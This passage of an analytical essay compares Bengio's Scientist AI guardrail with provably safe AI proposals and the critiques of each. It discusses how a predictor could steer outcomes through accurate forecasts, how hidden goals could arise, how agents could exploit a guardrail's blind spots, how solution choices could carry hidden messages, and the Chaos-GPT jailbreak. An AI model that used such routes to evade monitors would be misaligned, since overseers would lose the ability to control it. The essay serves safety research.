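The guardrail sends further queries to the same Predictor. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would. Before showing the user this figure, the surrounding software queries the Predictor for the probability of a listed harm if the user sees the figure and if the user does not. The Predictor estimates a 30% chance that releasing the figure would cause the harm, so the software withholds it.

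The 2026 paper measures the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). An answer that raises the chance of a disaster from 0.1% to 1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 40% to 50% adds only 0.4. A threshold of 1 would therefore block the first answer, which adds less than one percentage point, and allow the second, which adds ten. Designers who wanted to limit the absolute increase would need an additional rule.

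The test also assumes that saying nothing is safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system would need a separate analysis if its silence were itself risky, as it might be in an emergency ward.

Designers can describe the harms in ordinary English. If a description is ambiguous, the Predictor should give some probability to each reading, which makes a refusal more likely. Bengio regards this as a major advantage over approaches that need a mathematical definition of harm, which he thinks is essentially impossible to write for anything involving people and society.

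### The 2026 theorem

Bengio and colleagues set out to show that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that works towards some harmful event by giving misleading answers. They choose an event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor is *dangerous* if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit. They then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands according to their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior overall. The theorem is

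P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The bound applies at every step of training, so it also covers a run that stops early.

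The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C times what it was before, and so at most C × R. The average over the bands therefore cannot exceed C × R either. The proof is sound, but the bound is useful only if C × R is small, and according to the paper, nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the Predictor is guarding a mental-health chatbot, and severely harming 100 users would require it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each. If 1% of the predictors in a band would make any particular mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

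Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Without independence, a predictor with a general blind spot for slow psychological manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one predictor in a million did so, R would be about one in a million or more. They point out that broad errors tend to move a predictor into a different band. But R is the largest share in any band, so this helps only if such blind spots are rare in every band.

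In the April interview, Bengio described the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could not do without incredible luck, and asked what evil could come from such a network. This is reassuring about typical random networks, which can do almost nothing. But the theorem also needs dangerous predictors to be rare among the random networks that happen to predict as well as a fully trained model. Such a network would be very capable, but nobody could find one by sampling. The 2026 paper acknowledges that rarity within this group is a stronger claim and that the argument needs it.

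A tiny R would offer little reassurance if training searched for dangerous predictors. Bengio illustrates rarity with the board game Go. If one move in a hundred is good and a win takes a hundred good moves, random play wins with probability 10^−200. But programs rewarded for winning learn to win, because training greatly increases the share of winning strategies.

### Training without regard to consequences

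To keep C small, the design imposes a rule called *consequence-invariance*. No part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what would happen if people used its answers. LawZero compares the problem to a footballer on Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match. The rule excludes ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. It also excludes choosing between two saved versions of the model by how accurate their forecasts were after release, or by which one a company's customers liked better.

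The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Engineers can also record what happened after a release and add it to the data for a later training run, as long as it doesn't influence the current one.

Consequence-invariance makes it more plausible that C is small, but the theorem's proof doesn't use it and only assumes that C has some limit. Training responds to many features of a network, and dangerous predictors might share some of the features it favours. An appendix to the paper covers this possibility and gives an upper bound of e^(A − dΨ) on the chance of danger within a band. Here d is roughly the number of questions the Predictor can answer, and Ψ measures how unusual the dangerous patterns of error are. A covers everything that makes danger more likely, including the number of harmful patterns and any accidental clues that lead training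 towards them.

Because d is enormous, even a modest Ψ would make dangerous predictors extremely rare. The paper warns that this estimate can fail if the dangerous errors hardly affect the training loss. It also requires training to include a minimum share of questions about harm, which should make such errors raise the loss more, though only experiments could establish how much more.

They suggest one such experiment, in which researchers could train many predictors and search narrow bands for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

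For readers who doubt the assumption about C, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, and using it behind the guardrail is safe if using the posterior there would be safe. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, because small risks accumulate. A hundred answers could each add 0.05 to the log-odds of a disaster, and all of them would pass a threshold of 1. If their effects were additive, together they would raise the probability of disaster from 0.1% to about 13%. Anyone deploying the system would have to show that this does not happen.

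The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it does not count hazards that the training data fail to reveal. It does not cover isolated honest mistakes, interactions between several Predictors, or data chosen to steer the result. The guarantee also requires training from scratch. Adapting an existing language model would be a much cheaper way to get an early guardrail. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this would lose the guarantee, though he thought the result would probably be fine.

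### Forecasts that change the outcome

If enough voters trusted the Predictor, a forecast that either candidate would win an election could cause that candidate to win. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for predictions about an imaginary world in which the system did not exist or had no influence. The system would then gain nothing by using its forecasts to influence events, but the forecasts would be less useful because they would leave out their own effects on the real world. A commenter on the forum post announcing the paper thought the method would fail if AI systems colluded.

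The 2026 design takes into account that publishing a forecast can affect the outcome. Suppose a candidate will win with probability 0.9 if her published figure is above one half, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. Either 0.9 or 0.1 would be accurate if published, so software outside the Predictor must choose between them using written criteria that people can inspect, or publish nothing. Sometimes every published figure would be wrong, as when diners avoid a restaurant if it is forecast to be busy and crowd in if it is forecast to be quiet. The software then looks for the figure that is least wrong.

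This is an improvement, because it takes the choice away from a network that nobody fully understands. But the people who write the criteria still have to decide which accurate forecast to publish, and in the election example their choice determines who wins.

Bengio and colleagues also describe a case in which a predictor could steer outcomes while making only accurate forecasts. A number goes up or down by one at each step. If the Predictor puts the chance of a rise anywhere between 25% and 75%, that becomes the actual chance. It could therefore drive the number towards 5 by forecasting that a rise is likely when the number is below 5 and that a fall is likely when it is above 5.

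The strict mathematical version of consequence-invariance is meant to exclude this. It requires a predictor to give matching answers when futures that were equally likely at the outset are swapped. Any pull towards +5 would therefore need an equal pull towards −5, but a pull towards zero is still allowed, because swapping up and down leaves zero where it is. The authors say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries a situation has, and they leave that question open. They also impose the requirement on the training process rather than on every predictor it produces, because a half-trained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

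### Turning an oracle into an agent

The standard objection to an *oracle*, an older name for an AI that only answers questions, is that people will act on its answers. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post about the 2025 proposal, gives the example of someone asking how to cure cancer and receiving a list of steps, one of which is to build an AI agent. A commenter on the 2025 announcement argued that it is easy to train a system that only classifies chess moves by quality, but that the system becomes a chess player as soon as somebody plays the moves it rates highest.

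Another participant, who said the paper's arguments were Bengio's and not their own, replied that what matters is how people train the system. One extreme would be an AI that takes many actions a second for years and learns from a company's share price. Today's language models are well short of that because they train on shorter tasks with less connection to the outside world. The other extreme is a system whose training depends only on its answers, not on their effects. An agent chooses its outputs for their effects, so it would say different things to people who would react differently, whereas an oracle's answer depends only on what is true.

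The critic agreed that this kind of training makes agency less likely, but thought people could accidentally build an agent whenever an oracle's answers regularly affected the world. Someone else gave the example of asking an oracle what code to put into a robot and then installing whatever it recommended.

The defender is right that assessing a plan accurately is not scheming. But searching for the plan with the best assessment is a form of optimisation, even if the assessor has no goals. Suppose the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful plan in a thousand. It would almost certainly block a single harmful plan, but if a program submitted 10,000 of them, about ten would get through. The damage would come from the search and not from any hidden goal in the Predictor, so the 2026 theorem would not rule it out.

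Bengio and colleagues had conceded part of this in 2025. They wrote that someone could turn the system into an unguarded agent by asking it what to do next and telling it what happened, and that preventing that would take security measures and laws as well as technical guardrails.

### Whether it could keep up

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also predicted that a system that does not act would fall behind those that do, because the best way to do science is to go and look for the missing information. It added the theoretical objection that a system that never acts could not learn how the world works, however much data it had. When two things occur together, observation alone often cannot show whether one causes the other or something else causes both.

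A system can learn about causes from a report of a randomised trial without having run the trial, so that claim is too strong. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the training data could include records of what any agent did and what happened next. A commenter on the forum post noted that some assumptions about causes are easy to obtain, such as that causes generally precede effects and that people are usually right when they talk about causes. The author replied that a system relying on these would be an index of human knowledge, not a scientist.

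The author's argument is stronger where nobody has done the relevant experiment. The Predictor would have to report uncertainty, while an agent could run the experiment. Bengio proposes that the Predictor estimate how much each possible experiment would reveal, and that people or separate software carry out the best one. This should work for a planned laboratory study, but it is less convincing for skills such as using unfamiliar software, which an agent learns through thousands of small attempts.

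Bengio also thinks that Scientist AI might be more capable than current models, because it would reason in explicit steps and learn causal relationships that still hold when circumstances change. Nobody has built the system at full scale, so this is still a prediction.

A commenter on the 2025 announcement suggested that if a less agentic method needs more computing power to reach a competitive level of ability, the extra computing power might bring back some of the agency. The commenter thought that perhaps only experiments could show whether the method would reduce agency more than the extra computing power increased it.

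The guardrail's ability matters too, because a cleverer agent might disguise what it was doing. Bengio said in the interview that a guardrail would need less computing power than the agent it watches, since it specialises in predicting harm. Yet he also criticised the small monitors that companies already use, saying that a smarter agent could find a loophole in them. The Predictor's honesty would not remove that problem, because an honest guardrail can still fail to detect harm.

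### What the Predictor might not tell

Some critics think the proposal leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved. A capable network may work out things that never appear in its answers, and researchers call the problem of extracting them *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. Training on human text teaches a network what people would say, and for many important questions nobody has the correct answers needed to teach it anything else.

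Bengio claims only a partial solution. In his 2025 talk, he treated the Predictor as a classifier that answers true, false or unknown. He argued that, with enough data and computing power, it might not disclose all of its knowledge, but it would not confidently assert something false. Future harm is rarely certain either way, so the guardrail would have the Predictor classify statements such as "the probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95". Given the data and the starting assumptions, that statement is either true or false. If the Predictor answered "unknown", the guardrail would refuse.

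It is much better for a safety device to fail by refusing than by approving something harmful. But too many refusals would make it useless, and companies would be tempted to raise the threshold for refusing. According to the 2026 version of the argument, as training continues, the Predictor will be confidently wrong on a shrinking share of the questions that come up in normal use. Rare confident errors can remain, and an adversary would look for them.

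More worryingly, the network could develop something like a goal of its own while still producing sensible explanations. The commenter who wanted a less sharp line between agents and non-agents suggested a model that learns to predict deceptive agents might apply what it learned to its own behavior. The commenter also thought basically all the safeguards in the 2025 paper would fail against superhuman ability.

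Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would either appear in the Predictor's written explanations, where people could find it, or require a long series of coordinated errors in answers to questions about harm. Training penalises such errors, and their theorem treats them as rare. They concede that a network could hold beliefs it cannot put into words. For those beliefs, their reply depends entirely on the errors being rare, which is the claim about R and C that nobody has yet tested. Scientist AI may well make hidden goals less likely than reinforcement learning does, but the evidence does not yet justify Bengio's description of the remaining chance as astronomically small.

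### The move towards agents

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues presented non-agentic AI as an alternative to the race to build agents. They allowed that others might build agents anyway, but they emphasized getting many of the benefits of advanced AI from a system that only explains and predicts.

By the autumn, Bengio was describing the Predictor as one part of a larger project that would include safe agents. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year. In April he told 80,000 Hours that this was mostly because of about eight months of mathematical work, and that the step after the guardrail would be an agentic Scientist AI with the same kind of guarantees. He said that he could have communicated this better, and that his earlier presentations had focused on predictors when the demand was for agents.

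The new agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal without breaking a safety rule, and it would favour actions that scored well. Bengio's interviewer pointed out that critics had once raised this method as an objection to the plan, and Bengio agreed that he now intended to do much the same thing while preserving the safety properties.

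Bengio's answer to the problem of search is to have a single network both choose actions and estimate their harm. If separate teams train an agent and its guardrail, the agent may learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, and Bengio called the fully adversarial case "hopeless". Engineers would train the single network not to strongly favor actions where its harm estimates were unreliable, and its outputs would include a measure of confidence to help with this.

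Controlling both sides is a sensible way to reduce the danger, but it does not remove it. The network's confident mistakes matter most, because its uncertainty estimates will not flag them. With an agent, safety would also depend more on the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues say that writing a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They can accept an imperfect definition in the 2026 paper because they are analysing a Predictor that does not search for ways around it. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will allow might find gaps in the definition even without aiming to.

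Bengio said in April that he could reuse the mathematics of the Predictor to show that the agent was safe. The paper LawZero released on 2 July does not do this, and it warns that its analysis no longer applies if developers train the Predictor on the results of its own actions. In its announcement, LawZero describes agentic versions as current research.

The shift gives Bengio a much better answer to the objection that a system without agency would lose to its competitors. In making it, he also concedes that the critics were right that an oracle easily becomes an agent and that people would strongly want one. He has not conceded that the agent must therefore have hidden goals. Separating knowledge from goals could still be worthwhile, because developers could then write the goals down and inspect them. But the case for the 2025 proposal was that the system would not pursue goals at all,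 and that argument does not apply to an agent.

The near-term plan has a different weakness. Until LawZero can train its own agent, the guardrail would have to watch other companies' agents, whose training LawZero would not control. That is much closer to the adversarial case that Bengio considers hopeless. He expects such a guardrail to reduce the risk somewhat and buy time for the more ambitious version.

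## Arguments for and against provably safe AI

While Bengio hopes to make hidden goals extremely unlikely, Tegmark and Omohundro want to make certain harms impossible. They compare a chip that runs only proven programs to a universe whose physics rules out perpetual motion. Some of their critics build verification tools and don't object to proofs, but doubt that anyone can describe the main dangers of AI precisely enough to prove anything useful about them.

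### From a proof to a working machine

*Proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is code that comes with its own safety proof. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work of producing it into four jobs: discovering useful knowledge and algorithms, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Machine learning had already overtaken people at discovery for tasks such as translation, while people would continue to write the specification. In 2023 the bottleneck was writing and verifying the code, because programmers had verified whole operating systems only with "gargantuan effort".

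AI would never write the checker. One checker, for the proof language Metamath, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. People would need to trust those 300 lines and the hardware running them, even if the proof was too long for anyone to read.

Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the proof's length. In Tegmark and Omohundro's simplified arithmetic, finding a proof of length 2n takes about 2^(2n) attempts, but if the statement at the halfway point is known, the two halves can be found separately in 2^n + 2^n attempts. For n = 20, that is about two million attempts instead of a trillion. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at choosing these halfway points, and AI has since become far better at proving theorems.

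Provably safe AI also requires turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary code. The network could write the code itself, as a physicist writes down a law of gravity, but Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AI already at human level could do this, by which time it might be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could extract the code by studying the network's internal workings. Tegmark gave a toy example in a short talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2023). He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and their software extracted Python code from it. They then proved that the code adds every pair of numbers correctly, including pairs that were not in the training data.

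Tegmark and Omohundro expect code extracted from a neural network to run as fast as the network itself, since the advantage of neural networks lies in learning. But addition is an easy test, because people already know a short algorithm for it and can say exactly what counts as a correct answer. A network that recognises sarcasm may not contain a comparably short program, and nobody could write a specification for checking such a program.

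In the last step, chips, drones and laboratory machines would refuse any command that lacks a valid proof. Higher-level rules would govern how people may change the requirements, for instance by a precisely defined vote. Each device would erase its cryptographic keys if its sensors detected tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that this would let an attacker disable equipment just by triggering the sensors.

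They illustrate the plan with a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The group would have to get past safeguards in the design software, the chips running it, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus. This layering is a strength of the plan, since a mistake in one specification would not necessarily let the attack succeed.

### The "only path" claim

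In the subtitle of their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe AI the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly anything people can. Their argument starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that if a statement is true in every situation a set of axioms allows, it can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of possible states. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may well find it.

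This is sound for an isolated computer that the axioms describe completely. But the theorem does not guarantee a proof of manageable length, so a device could be safe without its designers having a usable proof. A device with only 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and there may be no proof much shorter than checking them all.

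A missing proof is even weaker evidence of danger when safety depends on the outside world, because the axioms may describe that world incompletely. Suppose a drug is harmless because an enzyme breaks it down, but the axioms leave out the enzyme. The axioms are then consistent with the drug killing people, so nobody can use them to prove that it is safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro also use "only" in two senses. In their abstract, they call their approach the only one that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI, which is close to true by definition if nothing short of a proof counts as a guarantee. Later they argue that it is likely the only way to avoid existential risk. For that to be true, practically every unproven system would eventually have to fail catastrophically.

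They support the stronger claim by pointing out that a clever adversary can fake evidence of safety but not a valid proof. They also mention that an anonymous hacker quickly turned one open-source chatbot into "Chaos-GPT", which had the goal of destroying humanity. These are good reasons to want proofs for the systems that guard nuclear weapons, but they do not show that every other approach will fail.

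### World model, specification and verifier

Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and David Dalrymple, of the British government's research agency ARIA, compared their plans at the Bletchley summit on AI safety and found them similar. The result was a paper with 17 authors, including Omohundro. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, ask for three things. A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen after each thing the AI might do. A *specification*, written in terms of that model, states which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* then establishes something like

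P(specification violated | AI's output, world model) ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest risk that society is willing to accept. An outright proof of safety is the case in which δ is zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part. World models range from none, through a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, to models that human experts have audited and models derived formally from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of a panel of judges to an account of everything people might want. Verifiers have levels from 0 to 10, with ordinary testing at the lower levels. Only the top three levels give strong guarantees, and the lowest of these consists of tests that come with a calculation of how much they have left uncovered.

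This proposal is more flexible than the one from 2023. It accepts probability bounds as well as proofs, and the AI can remain an unreadable neural network if the verifier approves what it produces. Dalrymple and colleagues also concede that researchers might get a guarantee without a separate world model, by extracting a readable strategy from a network and proving things about it directly. They think a world model will often be easier, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

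Proponents of provably safe AI want this research to proceed alongside testing and interpretability, but they consider testing alone inadequate for dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before better theory cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but engineers made bridges safer with calculations and generous safety margins, not formal guarantees.

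### The DNA synthesis machine

Dalrymple and colleagues adapted the DNA machine from the 2023 paper as one of their examples. The specification requires rejecting any sequence that could help produce a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance, and accepting sequences that would benefit people. The world model describes how molecular structure relates to disease. An AI "bioengineering agent" verifies that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a conservative limit.

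Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool with about a million users, criticised the 2023 version in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said it would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not yet know what all human DNA does, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art. The 2024 version has a further difficulty because whether a sequence *could be used* for harm depends on the buyer as well as the molecule.

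Omohundro replied in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025), a defence of the 2024 paper by one of its authors. He wrote that he and Tegmark had assumed a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would provably make nothing else. They had never meant the machine to work out which DNA is safe, he added. The passage in the 2023 paper does not mention a list, and it requires design software to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", so Hatfield-Dodds's reading was a natural one. The narrower version is much more plausible, however. The table shows how the burden grows as the requirement becomes more ambitious.

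| Requirement | What the world model must describe | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Make only sequences on an approved list | The machine | The list is safe, and nobody can join approved pieces into something dangerous |
| Never make certain known pathogens | The machine | Nobody orders a new or altered pathogen |
| Make nothing that helps a virus enter human cells | The machine, and how proteins interact with cell membranes | Nothing the machine makes does harm in another way |
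| Make nothing that people could use for harm | The machine, human biology and the behaviour of buyers | The definition of harm and the whole model are right |

With an approved list, all three parts are ordinary engineering. The specification is that every sequence the machine makes is on the list. The world model covers the processor, the control software and the chemical steps that add one base, or letter, of DNA at a time. The verifier has to prove that no input, however cleverly designed, can make the software start making an unlisted sequence.

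Even this specification is slightly wrong. Suppose the chemistry adds a wrong base once in every thousand steps. A sequence of 1,000 bases would then be error-free with probability 0.999^1,000, or 37%, so most of the molecules would not be on the list. The engineers would have to prove instead that the machine only *attempts* listed sequences, and assume that random errors are harmless. That assumption is almost certainly true, but it is a claim about biology that the proof would not cover.

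The owner would also need to know that the machine is the one the proof describes. Andrew Dickson, whose critique Ammann quotes at length, pointed out that its chips might contain a back door or a manufacturing defect. Tegmark and Omohundro had themselves described an attack in which a capacitor hidden on a chip slowly charges until it opens a back door. Ammann suggests using tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties each proof to a particular device. The owner would still have to trust the factory, unless it too operated under the kind of verified controls that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

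An approved list would also delay work on any new sequence until the board had examined it. Ammann proposes a test that could handle new sequences. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body. Ammann replies that this is necessary only for a precise prediction, such as how often a patient will cough. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she says, it would be enough to simulate each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether the pair could let the virus in. Each simulation would cover a patch of membrane with a radius of only 100 nanometres.

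The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and a cruder version based only on which proteins bind to each other would also reject many drugs. Ammann would therefore allow a suspicious sequence if scientists had an antibody that neutralised it. She acknowledges that all this is too hard at present. The test also covers only harm through infection, whereas the specification in the 2024 paper includes toxic chemicals. Still, her answer shows that a safety proof can sometimes avoid most of the complexity that makes exact prediction hopeless.

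### Proofs about models

Dickson objects more broadly that a proof applies to a description of the world, not to the world itself. He gives the example of NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to show that software bugs would not make the lander fail, but they did not prove that it would land safely or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

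Hatfield-Dodds thinks adding a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Similar doubts predate both papers. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who worried that a proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revised their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is to make the specification keep the system within conditions where current physics is known to be accurate. They raise a more serious problem in a footnote. Even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on the state of human cells, which scientists would have to infer from data.

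In reply, Ammann argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. She wants models that are *sound overapproximations*, which allow for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not. Suppose an AI manages a power line that can carry 100 units. The model puts the existing load between 40 and 60 but gives no probabilities within that range. If the AI proposes to send 35 more, the verifier approves, because the total cannot exceed 95. If it proposes 45, the verifier refuses, because the total could reach 105, even though it would usually be lower.

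This answers the demand for complete data, because nobody has to predict the load exactly. But if a heatwave raises the existing load to 80, the approved plan overloads the line, even though every step of the proof was correct. Engineers could widen the range to be safer, but with a range of 40 to 100, the verifier would never approve any extra load.

Engineers can probably find a range that is both safe and useful for a power line, but Hatfield-Dodds doubts they can for the systems that matter most. Commenting on Ammann's post, he called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and said the whole programme was "vaporware" until somebody demonstrates it. Another participant thought it unfair to say this less than a year after the 2024 paper, when the first funded projects were still under way.

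Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, this minimum probability is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only about 90% for 100,000. Researchers have to estimate ε from data and judgement, so the guarantee can be no more reliable than that estimate.

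Partly for this reason, Ammann defends guarantees that last only a short time. In one design, an advanced AI controls a system while a simpler, more cautious controller stands by. The verifier only has to show that for the next couple of steps the system will stay in a condition from which the backup can recover, not that the AI will always behave safely. A separate monitor watches for events that the model did not predict and can also hand over control.

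Hatfield-Dodds liked the monitoring but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That is a fair complaint about the name, and Ammann says the approach does not promise "100% safety". The design makes sense because the proof holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. Monitoring suits an electricity grid, where the backup has time to act. It would be much less useful for a DNA synthesis machine, because nobody can recall a virus after its release.

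Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing them into a world model at least lets others challenge them. This is a substantial advantage over a testing regime whose assumptions nobody has written down. They further argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to model the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try.

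### Defining harm

Some specifications are easy to write. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with the requirement that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. They note that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000, so even simple requirements could do a lot of good.

A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the effect of advice can depend on many facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases of harm. Forbidding advice the chatbot *believes* is harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Designers could use something measurable in place of harm, but a powerful system might satisfy the measure while doing damage that the measure doesn't capture.

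They discuss several partial remedies. AI could suggest specifications and find cases where two of them conflict. Designers could learn the specification from people's behaviour, or verify that a machine playing Russell's assistance game benefits the person it is helping. The last two would still face the problem of working out what people want from their imperfect choices.

Ammann is more modest about where the approach applies. She thinks it suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, where designers can list the conditions a system must avoid without defining harm in general. She does not think it is promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She argues that many narrow applications could still together provide a lot of protection, especially for critical infrastructure.

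Hatfield-Dodds was frustrated that advocates discuss well-understood, closed problems when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but advanced AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. He acknowledged that these were often different advocates. The mismatch is still a serious weakness, because much of the danger that Tegmark and Omohundro describe comes from systems that can persuade people, write software and plan across many fields. A verified electricity grid would limit the damage such a system could do, but it would not make the system safe to talk to.

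Ammann suggests a way to get useful work from an untrusted AI. People would give it a problem and require a proof that its solution is correct and that no other solution exists. The AI could then only give the answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information and leaves no room for a hidden message. If 1,024 designs met the specification, however, the AI's choice among them could encode 10 bits. One commenter asked what fraction of economically valuable work people could put in this form. The fraction is probably small, since most useful requests, from writing a report to designing a bridge, have many acceptable answers.

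By 2026, Bengio, a core author of the 2024 paper, was himself raising the objection that harm can't be defined mathematically. He told 80,000 Hours that the dominant approach to making AI "safe by design" needs a formula that equals 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise, which he considers impossible to write. He said the approach would also mean completely redesigning how people build AI, with many fundamental questions still open.

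Bengio's criticism applies to the most ambitious goals of the 2023 paper. It is less fair to the 2024 framework, which allows several rival specifications at once and lets neural networks interpret some of their concepts. Dalrymple and colleagues listed Bengio's own research among their central examples. The plain-English descriptions of harm that Bengio now prefers are close to level 2 on their scale of specifications from 0 to 7, because people must trust a neural network to understand the word "harm".

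### Checking outputs instead of networks

Hatfield-Dodds also argued that large neural networks are impossible to verify usefully. A model with a few billion parameters is small by current standards but far too big for existing verification tools. The task would be simpler if the rounded numbers inside a computer were treated as exact, but he said the conclusions would then be irrelevant to the real model.

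Ammann largely agrees, and Omohundro accepts that verification is unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. He proposes putting a *gatekeeper* between the AI and the world. The network can perform any computation, but each solution it proposes must come with a proof that the solution meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes little computation, and lets the solution through only if the proof is valid.

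Omohundro says that both papers focused on gatekeepers. The 2023 paper did suggest that people could require "inscrutable" AI systems to prove that the actions they recommend are safe. But it concluded by describing a future in which all deployed AGI consists of proof-carrying code. With a gatekeeper, companies could keep their neural networks, and nobody would have to extract readable code from them, which was the least certain step in the original plan.

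The result is much closer to Bengio's guardrail, except that the gatekeeper requires a proof where the guardrail relies on an estimated probability. The specification also matters more, because the network behind the gate may be searching for omissions in it. A proof that an AI-written program sorts medical records correctly does not rule out that the program also sends copies to a stranger. Somebody has to anticipate that side effect, and every other one that matters, and forbid it in the specification.

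Tegmark has suggested that people could rely on powerful AI tools without building agents that pursue their own goals. Hatfield-Dodds objected that hand-written or verified software would not match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and that a tool easily becomes an agent, an objection critics have also made to Scientist AI. Omohundro replied that an AI that accepts only formally stated problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve anything people want solved.

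This leaves out the many things people want but cannot state formally. It also does not stop someone else from building an agent, which is why Omohundro wants controls on hardware. He acknowledged that these controls would be simpler if dangerous AI needed a trillion-dollar data centre, and that recent progress suggested models small enough for a phone could cause harm. In that case, phones would need the proof-checking chips too.

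Both sides want more verified software. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes using AI to write it, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other safety work. Ammann thinks it could end the constant contest between those who find security flaws and those who fix them. One commenter on her post doubted that better software security was an AI safety agenda. Another replied that security and safety were inseparable because AI laboratories were nowhere near able to stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

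### Results about what no system can prove

Another criticism uses mathematical logic to challenge the idea of a guarantee itself. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) proved in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. The theorem's meaning depends on how they define those three terms.

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
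- It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve.

The proof adapts Gödel's and Turing's work on the limits of logic and computation. For any AI system, A, that judges whether programs always finish running, one can write a program, G, that runs A on G's own code. G then runs for ever if A's answer is that G finishes, and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

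If A is safe, it cannot answer that G finishes, because giving that answer would make it false. A therefore gives some other answer, and G finishes. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G finishes, but A cannot give that answer, so people can solve a problem that A cannot. Engineers could build a new version of A that handles G, but someone could then write a new G that calls the new version. This simple argument assumes that A always gives an answer, and the full proof removes that assumption.

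Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning and to finding routes through networks. Another version concerns whether a program ever enters a state that people have labelled harmful, so the result is relevant to verifying safety. They also cover systems that give probabilities and only need to be right to within 0.25.

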